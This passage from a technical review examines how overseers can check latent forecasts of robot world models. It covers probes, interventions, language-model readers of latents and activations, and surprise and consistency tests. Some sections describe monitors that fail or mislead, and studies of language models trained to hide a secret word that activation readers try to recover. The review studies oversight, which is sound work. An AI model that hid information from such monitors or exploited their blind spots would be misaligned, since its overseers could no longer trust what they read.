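In the cup example, this turns (3, 3) into (1.8, 3.6), and the probe reads 2 cm, as it does for every edited latent, because only the constant $b$ is left. To test whether the predictor uses the cup's position, one would run it on $z$ and on $z'$ with the same action and compare the forecasts.

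The comparison needs a control because any large edit could disrupt the predictor by producing a latent unlike anything in the training data. *V-JEPA-LM* deleted a random set of 24 directions, chosen to remove as much of the latents' energy (their summed squared values) as deleting the speed directions did. Without this matching, the control could have a smaller effect just because it removed less energy. Deleting the random directions reduced accuracy only to 97.2%.

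### What the factor of 43 measures

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* used 400 synthetic clips with motion in eight directions. A probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of the 24-layer encoder and 100% by layer 7. Deleting the activation directions that carried this information at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of deleting random ones.

The intervention took place inside the frozen encoder, which processes existing frames. The result is good evidence that the encoder's later computations depend on motion direction, but it doesn't show how much a forecast changes when that information is missing. The abstract also reports the effect only as a ratio, and a ratio of 43 is possible even if both effects are small. On real videos the ratio was 5.3.

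Information about motion direction is also spread across many dimensions of the latent. The study found that it occupied 57% of them, or about 580 of 1,024. Joseph and colleagues used a different method, in which they trained a probe, deleted its directions, trained another on what remained and continued until the probes failed. They counted at most 136 dimensions through most of the network. By either count, deleting what a single probe found leaves many copies of the information, so a forecast that doesn't change after one deletion is weak evidence that the predictor doesn't use it.

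Changing the direction of motion took a similarly broad edit. Joseph and colleagues edited the latents of clips so that they would all indicate motion towards 90°. They checked the result with a separate probe, trained on clips not used to design the edit. Before the edit, this probe's readings were 83° from the target on average. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left the error above 50°, and using 20 probes reduced it to 12°. Here too, the experiment measured another probe's reading and involved no forecast.

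### Interventions on the forecast itself

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer. They forecast the results of many candidate actions from one starting state and checked whether actions with very different physical effects also had very different forecasts. In Two-Room, the rank correlation between differences in physical effects and differences in forecasts was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for a version trained to reconstruct the actions and resist image noise. Deleting the directions along which the forecasts varied most from action to action weakened this match much more than deleting random directions did.

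That is some evidence that the forecasts encode physical consequences in a few main directions. But those directions contain most of the variation by construction, so deleting them was bound to hurt more than deleting random ones. The edit also comes after the predictor has finished, so it shows what a planner would lose but not which facts the predictor relied on.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, edited the input instead. On Reacher, they shifted a single number in the latent and ran the result through the learned transition model. Editing before running the model is the right order for finding out what a predictor uses, and their model makes this easier because it is designed to give each physical variable its own number. They prove that this separation is possible if the observation determines the full state and different actions change the dynamics in enough different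 ways. For a state of $d$ variables, the proof requires $2d+1$ suitable actions, so seven for a pendulum described by three numbers. The first condition excludes cases like the hot wax, where the camera doesn't capture the temperature.

WorldModelLens offers the same kind of test for ordinary models. It replays a recorded episode, overwrites a chosen part of the latent and records how the model's predicted future changes. Challagundla and colleagues have fully demonstrated the toolkit only on I-JEPA, a still-image model, and list larger models as work in progress. Tools for intervening on forecasts therefore exist, but the strong published results are about encoders.

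### From encoded latents to forecasts

An overseer has to apply the probe to a forecast $\hat z$, while its training data usually consist of encoded latents $z$. For a linear probe, the difference between the two readings is exactly

$$(W\hat z + b) - (Wz + b) = W(\hat z - z).$$

Only the part of the forecast error that lies along the probe's weights affects the reading. In the cup example, an error of (0, 1) moves the reading by 5 cm. An error of (1, 2) is five times as large in squared distance but doesn't move the reading, because its two contributions cancel (10 − 10 = 0). The overall size of the error therefore doesn't determine whether the probe gives the right position.

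Overall similarity is an unreliable guide for nonlinear probes too. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) tested the same kind of probe on several frozen encoders while hiding parts of the video. Under the heaviest masking, VideoPrism's latents stayed more than 0.98 similar to the originals (1 means the same direction), but the probe's accuracy at naming the action fell to 2.7%, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1. Those latents came from masked videos, not a predictor, but the same caution applies to any check that accepts a forecast because it lies close to familiar latents.

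Over longer horizons, the forecasts may not even be close to the encoded outcomes. *Probing LeWM*, a blog post with published code, tested LeWorldModel on Push-T and found that the cosine distance between the two (1 minus the same cosine similarity) was about 0.1 after one step and about 0.8 after ten. After ten steps, the forecasts were also practically the same whichever actions the predictor received. A probe would still output a position for such a forecast, and the position alone wouldn't show that it was worthless.

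Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's rollout-only planner for TD-MPC2 chose its actions from probe readings of forecasts. It succeeded with models trained on true states, so the probes can't have misread most of those forecasts. It did worse with models trained on camera images, where bad forecasts and bad readings could both have contributed.

When a probe gives a wrong reading on a forecast, one can narrow down the source of the error by waiting for the outcome and probing the encoded frame as well. If that reading is also wrong, the error comes from the encoder or the probe. If it is right, either the predictor erred or the probe doesn't work on forecasts. Video encoders complicate this comparison because the latent for one moment can contain information from later frames in the same clip. *JEPAhead* (2026), a forecasting model for driving, avoids this leak by encoding a separate 32-frame window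 for each horizon. Each window ends at the target moment, and the model keeps only the last part of the latent.

Another option is to train the probe on forecasts, with the real outcomes as labels. Like the decoder that Caselli and colleagues trained this way, the probe can learn to correct the predictor's errors. This helps when the probe is used as an alarm, because the operator wants to know where the cup will be, but it makes the probe's output a misleading explanation of the planner's choice.

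Probes may also fail on scenes unlike those they were trained on. Joseph and colleagues trained direction probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. The probes transferred only from about a third of the way into the encoder, where direction is no longer tied to particular places in the image. This was a modest change of scene, since the ball and floor stayed the same.

### Labels exist only where people know the answer

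All the probes above learned from known answers. Simulators provided most of these answers, since they store the position and speed of every object. A real robot can label some facts itself, such as the position of its gripper. Other facts become known afterwards. For example, if the cup topples, the operator can go back and label the forecast that preceded the fall. Labels for common and visible outcomes are therefore fairly easy to get.

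Accidents are rare and expensive, which limits how many real examples a probe can be tested on. Suppose a company has recorded 20 accidents and a probe detects all 20 on a fair test. A probe that misses 14% of such accidents would still pass that test about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the probe would have to detect about 300 accidents without a miss. Simulated accidents can supply the missing examples, but then the probe also has to work on real ones.

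Other facts can't be labeled even after waiting. If no sensor records the wax's temperature, people can only guess how to label the frames, and a probe trained on those guesses learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes. For this reason, some researchers train probes without labels, using only the logical relation between a statement and its negation.

A probe, like any measuring instrument, must be calibrated against known cases. A thermometer remains useful at temperatures nobody checked because a well-understood law connects its reading to the temperature. A probe relies on a statistical pattern in its training examples, so it may be unreliable on forecasts unlike those examples, which are the ones where an overseer needs it most.

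## Can a latent forecast be put into words?

A probe is trained to answer one question, chosen in advance. An operator deciding whether to approve a push may have a different question, such as what the gripper will be touching when it stops. A language model that could read latent forecasts would let the operator ask any question in plain words, but it could also give a fluent answer that the latent doesn't support.

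### Feeding a latent to a language model

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a vector before processing it. Researchers can put a latent in the place of a word if they first convert it to the right size. The simplest converter is a linear layer, $e = Az + b$, which has the same form as a linear probe but thousands of outputs. The model receives $e$ and a question $q$, and training adjusts the converter, and usually the language model too, to minimise

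$$-\sum_{k} \log p(w_k \mid e, q, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}),$$

where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the words of the correct answer. The sum is small when the model gives each correct word a high probability.

In the cup example, one training item would pair the latent (3, 3) with the question "Is the cup upright?" and the answer "yes". Another would pair (3, 0) with the same question and the answer "no". Because the question is the same, the model has to use the latent to get both right. But if nearly every cup in the training data stays upright, the model can score well by always answering "yes".

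### Choosing among described plans

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built a reader of this kind for a real Franka arm. Their system, FOREWARN, works with a control policy that imitates human demonstrations. The policy has learned several ways of doing each task, and some of them are wrong for the occasion. Before the arm moves, the system goes through five steps:

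1. The policy proposes 100 action plans, and a clustering step merges them into six.
2. A world model, DreamerV3, forecasts 64 latents for each plan, of which the system keeps 16.
3. A linear layer converts these latents into inputs for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model. They replace the output of its usual image encoder.
4. The model writes a sentence about each plan, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
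5. The same model receives the six sentences and the user's instruction, and picks a plan.

The whole process takes 3.7 seconds, of which the forecasts take 0.1. To train the reader, the team described recorded successes and failures by hand and paired each description with the forecast for the same actions. They kept the world model frozen. It had learned to reconstruct images, so its latents probably keep more visible detail than a JEPA's.

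The arm had to pick up a cup to serve to a guest, pick up a bag of chips without crushing them, and put a fork in a bowl hygienically. The team then changed the instructions so that a different plan became the right one, for instance by stating that the cup's handle was covered in oil. The table shows success rates under the original and new instructions.

| Method | Cup, original | Bag, original | Fork, original | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
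|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Success classifier on the latents | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Reader that picks a plan without describing it | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Descriptions without forecasts | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per method, but their error margins fit ten trials per figure, so small differences mean little, though large ones are still informative. A plain classifier matched FOREWARN until the instruction changed, then kept choosing plans that had counted as successes under the old one. Descriptions help here because the language model can judge the same predicted outcome by a new standard.

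The team judged 87% of the descriptions correct for the cup and 75% for the bag. These figures rose only to 92% and 77% when the reader received latents encoded from the real outcome, so prediction errors seem to explain few of the wrong descriptions. Most of the others must come from the encoder or the reader. Yet Wu and colleagues blame the system's failures mainly on the world model, which was right 80% of the time in their breakdown of the cup task, compared with 90% for the descriptions.

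The reader's training may explain how its descriptions could be more accurate than the forecasts they describe. The reader was trained on forecasts paired with what happened, so it may have learned to correct the predictor's errors, as could a decoder or probe trained the same way. It also learns from human descriptions what people would say about an outcome, which may differ from what the latent represents.

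As a comparison, the team decoded the forecasts into pictures and had GPT-4o describe them. It was right 36% of the time for the cup and 33% for the bag. But GPT-4o had no training on these tasks and did poorly even with real camera images (61% for the cup and 43% for the bag), so the comparison doesn't show that latents are easier to read than pictures.

### Readers of language-model activations

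Researchers have tested verbal readers more thoroughly on *activations*, the vectors that a language model computes for each word at each of its layers. Activations are convenient for testing because researchers can teach a model a fact and then check whether the reader finds it, but they aren't forecasts of a physical scene.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of Llama-3-8B, the reader, to answer questions about the original's activations. They gave the original an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question. In some training examples, the reader received only the activations from the ordinary question, so that it couldn't learn to copy the answer from the instruction's words. Those activations still contain some information about the instruction, because a language model computes each one partly from the words before it.

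In one test, the original model played one of 25 scientists, and the reader had to identify the scientist from the model's activations on the user's messages. The reader beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points, although GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including the replies. In a test with 25 characters who were more varied and easier to tell apart, the lead was 2.7 points.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation. They insert an activation $v$ by adding it to the reader's own vector $h$ at a placeholder:

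$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling lets one reader handle activations of very different sizes, but it removes any information stored in the length of $v$.

The researchers tested the reader on 20 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the reader activations from a prompt containing only a name. It answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so the reader missed most of what they had learned.

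These are good research results, but an operator would find such a reader hard to use. Karvonen and colleagues report that its answers are often wrong and that it usually gives one even when its confidence is low, since they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

### Answers that come from somewhere else

The main objection to verbal readers is that their answers may come from the prompt or from their training instead of from the latent forecast. A correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which source the reader used.

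In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the LatentQA reader and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a language model without training it to read them. They first gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 the original text and a question, for example about a country's currency, without the activations. It answered 64% correctly over six kinds of question. The LatentQA reader, working from activations, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the text.

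Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations, a method called *text inversion*. When ordinary Llama 3 answered from the recovered text, it again averaged 64%.

The team then tested the readers on facts available only to the model under study, which they had trained on invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. Both readers scored 0% on all six attributes. After the team trained the LatentQA reader on the same invented world, it scored between 15% and 33% on people held out for testing.

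In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the invented facts and the model under study had not. A faithful reader would have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader scored between 12% and 45%. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But only the reader had learned those values, so even the guesses came from the reader and not from the model under study.

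A reader that puts a robot's latent forecasts into words could make the same kind of error. If nearly every cup held by its handle in the training data was lifted safely, the reader may detect the grip in the latent and write that the cup is lifted, even when the forecast contains a slip.

Later readers do use the activations to some extent. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the invented people had ordinary foods and sports, which are easier to guess, but the trained readers still beat an untrained one, which scored about 5%. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested readers on twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The readers named the word at 14–27% of positions in the text. Text inversion alone wouldn't produce the word, since the models never say it, but a reader might guess it from the hints.

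Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reader the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. The method recovered the word for most of the models they tested. False alarms also need to be checked, because if a reader often writes "moon" for models with other secrets, "moon" in a reading is weak evidence that "moon" is the secret.

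### Swapping and blanking latents

A simple control is to replace the latent with zeros or an average and ask the same questions. If accuracy doesn't change, the reader wasn't using the latent. If it falls, the reader's answers may have depended on the latent's content, or the unfamiliar input may have caused errors. Swapping in a real latent from another case avoids this ambiguity. In the cup example, replacing (3, 3) with (3, 0) and keeping the same question should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

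Several teams have blanked the "imagined" latents that some vision-language models generate while working on a visual problem. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros and Gonçalves (2026) replaced these latents with uninformative dummies and found no effect on accuracy. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also concludes that such latents act more like placeholders. But in *UniVLR* (2026), accuracy fell when the team zeroed the latents, added noise or repeated the first one. These models produce their own latents rather than reading another network's forecasts, but the split results are still a reason to run the control on every new reader, since a similar design doesn't guarantee that the latents affect the answer.

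Wu and colleagues didn't blank or swap FOREWARN's latents, but two of their results serve a similar purpose. A model trained on the same descriptions, with the current image and the planned actions but no forecast, was right 37% of the time in the cup task, which is close to guessing among the three kinds of outcome (held by the handle, held by the rim, failed). The normal use of FOREWARN is also a kind of swap. All six plans share a starting scene and an instruction, so only the latents can make the descriptions differ.

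This is good evidence that the reader uses the latents, but not that it uses the predicted outcome. The latents also contain the arm's path, and the reader could infer from the path alone which part of the cup the gripper will reach. Ruling this out would require pairs of forecasts in which the arm moves identically but the object responds differently, for example because one cup is slippery. Such pairs would probably help in training too, as counterfactual examples did in *V-JEPA-LM*.

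### Rebuilding the latent from the text

FOREWARN, the LatentQA reader and activation oracles all learn at least partly from labelled answers. A *natural language autoencoder*, the type of reader that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used, does not use them. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery possible. The method is appealing for forecasts that nobody can label, although the studies here apply it only to language models.

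Checking a verbalizer by reconstructing the latent from its text resembles re-encoding a decoded picture, and it has a similar weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "toppled" for every (3, 3) and "upright" for every (3, 0). The reconstructor can learn this code and recover both latents perfectly, while the operator always reads the opposite of the truth. A verbalizer that starts as an ordinary language model is unlikely to drift that far, but the reconstruction score wouldn't show it if it did.

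Descriptions can still contain smaller inventions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the growth of unsupported statements during training. Its alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of rebuilding a single one. In three families of language model, Flow-NLA slowed this growth and preserved the descriptions' usefulness.

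### What a forecast loses as text

Any short description leaves out most of a latent. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 312 bits ($20 \times \log_2 50{,}000$), while LeWorldModel's 192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, take up 3,072 bits. The omissions don't matter if the description contains the fact the operator needs.

*Imagine, Don't Narrate*, by Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, reports that forecasts of conversations lost nearly all their useful signal when turned into text. The quantities of interest were hidden states such as a caller's trust or resistance, and the test environment, LID-Bench, supplies their true values. All three text-generating models tested, with 117 to 350 million parameters, had learned internally how these states change, but by the fifth step of a forecast, turning it into text had destroyed 89–100% of the signal. The project's web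 page, MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models*, adds that tripling the number of parameters didn't close the gap.

The study compared what each generator had learned internally with what remained in its own text. The project page describes this text as the other person's simulated next reply, which someone then has to analyse. People don't announce how much they trust somebody, so a realistic reply may contain little evidence of it. The 89–100% figure doesn't apply to a reader trained to answer "How much does the caller trust the agent?", because that is a different task. It also doesn't measure the loss from reading the latents of Social-JEPA, the team's own model, which forecasts conversations without producing text. The finding is a warning to anyone who plans to supervise such a system by reading simulated conversations, at least with generators this small.

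### Stating the goal in words

A model can also translate a person's sentence into a latent, so the user doesn't have to supply a picture of the desired result. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained one predictor to forecast the next latent from an action and also to predict later scenes from an instruction. For the second task, the predictor also receives a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and it predicts the latent of the scene when that fraction of the remaining task is done.

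The training examples come from demonstrations with a written instruction. For a demonstration of $G$ frames, numbered from 0, the team picks a starting frame $j$ and a later frame $k$ and sets

$$\rho = \frac{k - j}{G - 1 - j}.$$

With 101 frames, a start at frame 20 and a target at frame 60, $\rho$ is 40/80, or one half. At planning time, the model predicts several such subgoals, and the planner looks for actions whose rollout passes close to them. This worked better than planning towards a goal picture. On long routes with curves and hazards, its success rate was more than double that of a policy that imitated the same demonstrations.

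A planner given a goal in words could ignore them and go wherever the goal usually is, so this direction needs a swap control too. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) placed a decoy where the target normally was, and the system still went to the zone named in the sentence. *LaLa-World* (2026) also expresses actions in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one predictor can work for robots with different controls.

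An overseer could use the same mapping as an alarm, by turning "the cup is lying on its side" into a latent and measuring how close a forecast is to it. The model would need recordings of toppled cups to learn which latent matches that sentence.

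## Can consistency tests find wrong forecasts without knowing the outcome?

A consistency test checks whether a forecast fits with the model's other forecasts, or with the kinds of change that the environment allows. If it doesn't fit, something is probably wrong, even though nobody knows the outcome yet. The test works directly on the forecast's numbers, so it avoids the errors that decoders, probes and verbal readers can add when they translate a forecast into something a person can judge.

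The best-known consistency tests need the outcome, but they show how much the distance between two latents can reveal about physics.

### Scoring a pair of videos

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measuring which one they look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this *violation-of-expectation* method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. In one pair of videos, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears.

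The model receives a few frames and forecasts the latents of the frames that follow. *Surprise* is the distance between this forecast $\hat z$ and the latents $z$ that the encoder computes from the real frames:

$$S = \|\hat z - z\|_1$$

The subscript means the distance adds up absolute differences without squaring them. The team repeated this calculation at successive points along each video and averaged the results. A pair counts as correct if the impossible video has the higher average, so random guessing would score 50%.

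In the cup example, suppose the forecast is (3, 3). In the possible video, the cup slides to (3, 2), and the surprise is 0 + 1 = 1. In the impossible video, the cup vanishes during the push, the encoder returns (0, 2), and the surprise is 3 + 1 = 4. The difference is +3, so the pair counts as correct.

V-JEPA, trained only on ordinary videos, got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It also matched or beat human volunteers on a private IntPhys test. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. These are best-case figures because the team chose the number of input frames that worked best for each principle.

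The averages also hide large differences between physical principles. In GRASP, a slightly smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects stay up without support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It was not significantly better than untrained networks on solidity and collision, the principles that matter most for predicting whether a robot arm will hit a bystander.

### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the scenes more realistic and the shortcuts harder to use. Each scene has four videos. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and it either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it, so the ball's path alone doesn't show whether a video is possible.

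| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scores almost perfectly on the original IntPhys benchmark but far lower on the new one. V-JEPA 2 does slightly better than V-JEPA on the new benchmark but worse on the original.

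Robot world models take actions as input, so Maes and colleagues adapted the test for LeWorldModel. Halfway through a recorded episode, they either moved objects to random positions or changed an object's colour. Moving the objects raised surprise significantly in all three environments, but changing the colour did not. For DINO-WM, both changes raised surprise in the two simpler environments, and neither did in the cube task.

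### What else raises the error

An operator watching a robot has only one video, with no matched impossible version to compare it against, so they need a fixed threshold for surprise. Garrido and colleagues found that using a threshold was much harder than comparing matched videos. For object permanence on IntPhys, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a difference smaller than the typical variation between individual videos. Using the highest surprise in each video instead widened the gap to 0.61 versus 0.58.

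In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested a threshold on simulated scenes in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The table shows which motion had the higher average error in V-JEPA 2.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
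| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. A predictor that always forecasts a continued fall would produce this pattern, and so would an encoder whose latents for a stopped ball are hard to predict.

The team set one threshold using separate scenes. Its accuracies on possible and impossible clips averaged 53.9%. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every ball that came to rest on the platform. The encoder may be part of the problem, since linear probes on V-JEPA 2's latents distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 only 58% of the time.

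Changes that have nothing to do with physics also affect the error. When Hristov and colleagues gave LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a similar model the reverse of the action actually taken, the error rose in all three, as it should. But colour changes raised it too, including in LeWorldModel, so the non-significant result from Maes and colleagues doesn't show that the model ignores colour. In DINO-WM, a hue change raised the error about 16 times as much as a wrong action that altered the pixels by a similar amount. An alarm based on this error could react more to a recoloured scene than to a robot moving the wrong way.

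A model can correctly assign more surprise to an impossible video than to its possible twin because of errors in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames where the two videos in each pair differ and computed surprise only there. They tested a small V-JEPA partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children. The local and whole-picture measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-picture measure was right, so the higher error came from outside the violation. The model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure, so many of these disagreements may be noise. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still close to chance.

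In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) suspected that V-JEPA's error responds more to unusual motion than to impossible physics. A teleporting object involves both, so they tested videos that were mirrored, turned upside down or played backwards. These changes keep the basic statistics of motion the same. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but an upside-down or reversed one often isn't. On GRASP, the error rose for the upside-down and reversed videos and not for the mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys, it rose for the mirrored videos instead, which casts doubt on what the 98% score measures.

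The latents do contain information about the direction of time in at least some videos. When Alrasheed and colleagues played real clips of hand actions backwards, classifiers using V-JEPA's latents often changed their prediction to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. So the result on IntPhys doesn't mean the encoder always discards this information.

Even a perfect score on all these benchmarks would measure only the model's performance on scenes already filmed. It would be a reason to trust the model more in similar scenes, but it wouldn't check the forecast for the next push, because we can't compute surprise until the camera records the result.

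### One long step against several short ones

Some comparisons are possible before the robot moves. The two-level system that Caselli and colleagues built on LeWorldModel has one predictor for single steps and another for a whole series of actions. Given the same starting latent and the same actions, the two should arrive at the same place. If $\hat f$ forecasts one step and $\hat f_2$ forecasts two at once, their disagreement is

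$$d = \big\|\hat f_2(z_t, a_t, a_{t+1}) - \hat f\big(\hat f(z_t, a_t),\, a_{t+1}\big)\big\|.$$

Suppose the long forecast puts the cup at (3, 3), upright, and the two short ones lead to (3, 0), toppled. These two points are 3 apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances from any latent the encoder later computes from the real outcome must add up to at least 3, so at least one forecast will miss by 1.5 or more. The operator knows this before the push, without any labels or past outcomes, but doesn't know which forecast is wrong.

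Agreement between the two routes doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are right. A collapsed model maps every observation to the same latent $c$, and its predictors return $c$ for every action. Both routes end at $c$, so $d = 0$ and the model passes the test. A predictor that copies the current latent unchanged also passes.

A model can also pass with varied latents and exact predictions. The earlier two-coordinate system had an encoder that kept only the shrinking coordinate $y$ and a predictor that computed $0.8z + 0.6a$. Applying this twice gives

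$$0.8\,(0.8z + 0.6a_1) + 0.6a_2 = 0.64z + 0.48a_1 + 0.6a_2,$$

which is also the correct two-step forecast of $y$. The two routes always agree, while the unseen coordinate grows without limit.

Real predictors trained on the same recordings are also likely to share mistakes. If no cup toppled in the training data, the long and short forecasts may both show the cup upright.

### Different actions should lead to different futures

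Because a collapsed model can pass any test of agreement, the operator also needs a test that requires forecasts to differ. The simplest is to forecast the results of two actions that should have different effects, such as pushing left and pushing right, and measure the distance between the forecasts, which is zero if the model has collapsed. This test would also have flagged LeWorldModel's ten-step forecasts in *Probing LeWM*, which were practically the same whichever actions the predictor received.

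Deciding how different two forecasts should be is harder. Two different pushes can leave the cup in the same place, either because both miss it or because it is wedged against a wall. A test that requires different forecasts for every pair of actions would therefore flag some correct forecasts as wrong, so someone has to choose pairs whose effects are known to differ.

Recovering the action from the forecast avoids that choice. It takes an *inverse network*, like the one that Toso and colleagues added during training, which estimates an action from the latents before and after it. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, prove that a collapsed model can't do well on a version of this test. Their inverse network has to pick the true action out of the $N$ actions in a training batch. With a collapsed encoder, its input is always the same pair $(c, c)$, so it assigns the same probabilities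 $p_1, \dots, p_N$ every time. Each action is the right answer exactly once, and the average penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i \;\ge\; \log N.$$

The two sides are equal only when every action gets a probability of $1/N$, as in random guessing. With four actions, the penalty can't fall below about 1.39.

Boylan and Hokamp use this penalty only in training, as an alternative to SIGReg, and discard the inverse network afterwards. On Two-Room, their model reached 91% of its goals, compared with 28% for a model trained on latent prediction alone.

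An operator could keep an inverse network and apply it to forecasts. In the cup example, pushing right leads from (1, 1) to (4, 0). If the predictor forecasts (4, 0) for a forward push, the inverse network should return "push right", and the mismatch would reveal the error. But when two actions have the same effect, the network can't tell which one the forecast was for, even if the forecast is perfect.

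The network may also identify the action from the gripper's position alone, so a forecast can pass while being wrong about the cup. A related weakness appeared in training. On Push-T, where the pusher affects the block only by touching it, Boylan and Hokamp's model succeeded in 87% of episodes, against 93% with SIGReg. They suggest that identifying the action puts too little weight on objects that the action only weakly controls.

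### Reachable from here, and reachable by this action

MEND (Alrasheed and colleagues) defines a *latent hallucination* as a forecast of an outcome that the real environment could not produce, and distinguishes two kinds. An *unreachable state* can't follow from the current state under any action, for example because the robot would have to pass through a wall. An *incorrect action outcome* could follow from the current state, but not from the action in question.

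Bayes' rule separates the two conditions:

$$P(\text{forecast} \mid \text{now, action}) \;\propto\; P(\text{forecast} \mid \text{now}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{now, forecast})$$

Here "now" is the current latent, the bar means "given", and the symbol $\propto$ leaves out a factor that doesn't depend on the forecast. The first term on the right measures whether the forecast is reachable from here, and the second whether it is reachable by this action. The second term is a form of action recovery, so an inverse network can estimate it. For the first, Alrasheed and colleagues train a denoising network:

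1. They take a real transition, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, from recorded data.
2. They add random noise of size $\sigma$ to the second latent, which gives $z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. They give the network $s_\theta$ the noisy latent and $z_t$, and train it to point back towards the clean one by minimising

$$\sigma^2\,\big\|s_\theta(z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon \mid z_t, \sigma) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big\|^2.$$

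4. They give the trained network a forecast in place of the noisy latent. If its output is large, the forecast is far from anything that normally follows $z_t$.

Suppose a real transition leads from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and the noise moves the second latent to (3.4, 1.7). The network learns to output the correction (−0.4, 0.3), up to a scale factor. After many such examples, it gives a small correction to a forecast near the usual results of a push and a large one to a forecast of (9, 9).

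The network never sees a forecast or an error label in training, so it learns how the environment changes rather than how one particular predictor behaves. Running it takes about half as much computation as one step of the world model's predictor. DINO-WM's latent is a grid of 196 vectors, each describing a patch of the image, and the network outputs a separate correction for each vector. Larger corrections show where in the image the forecast looks wrong.

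### How well MEND works

The team tested MEND on DINO-WM in two simulated navigation tasks. They labelled a forecast wrong if its error was above the median and right otherwise. For a detection baseline, they fitted a single bell curve to valid latents.

| Task | Detecting wrong forecasts, MEND (AUROC) | Detecting wrong forecasts, bell curve (AUROC) | Locating the error, MEND (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
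| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures what share of the flagged patches are wrong as the alarm threshold varies. Random flags would score 0.5 here.

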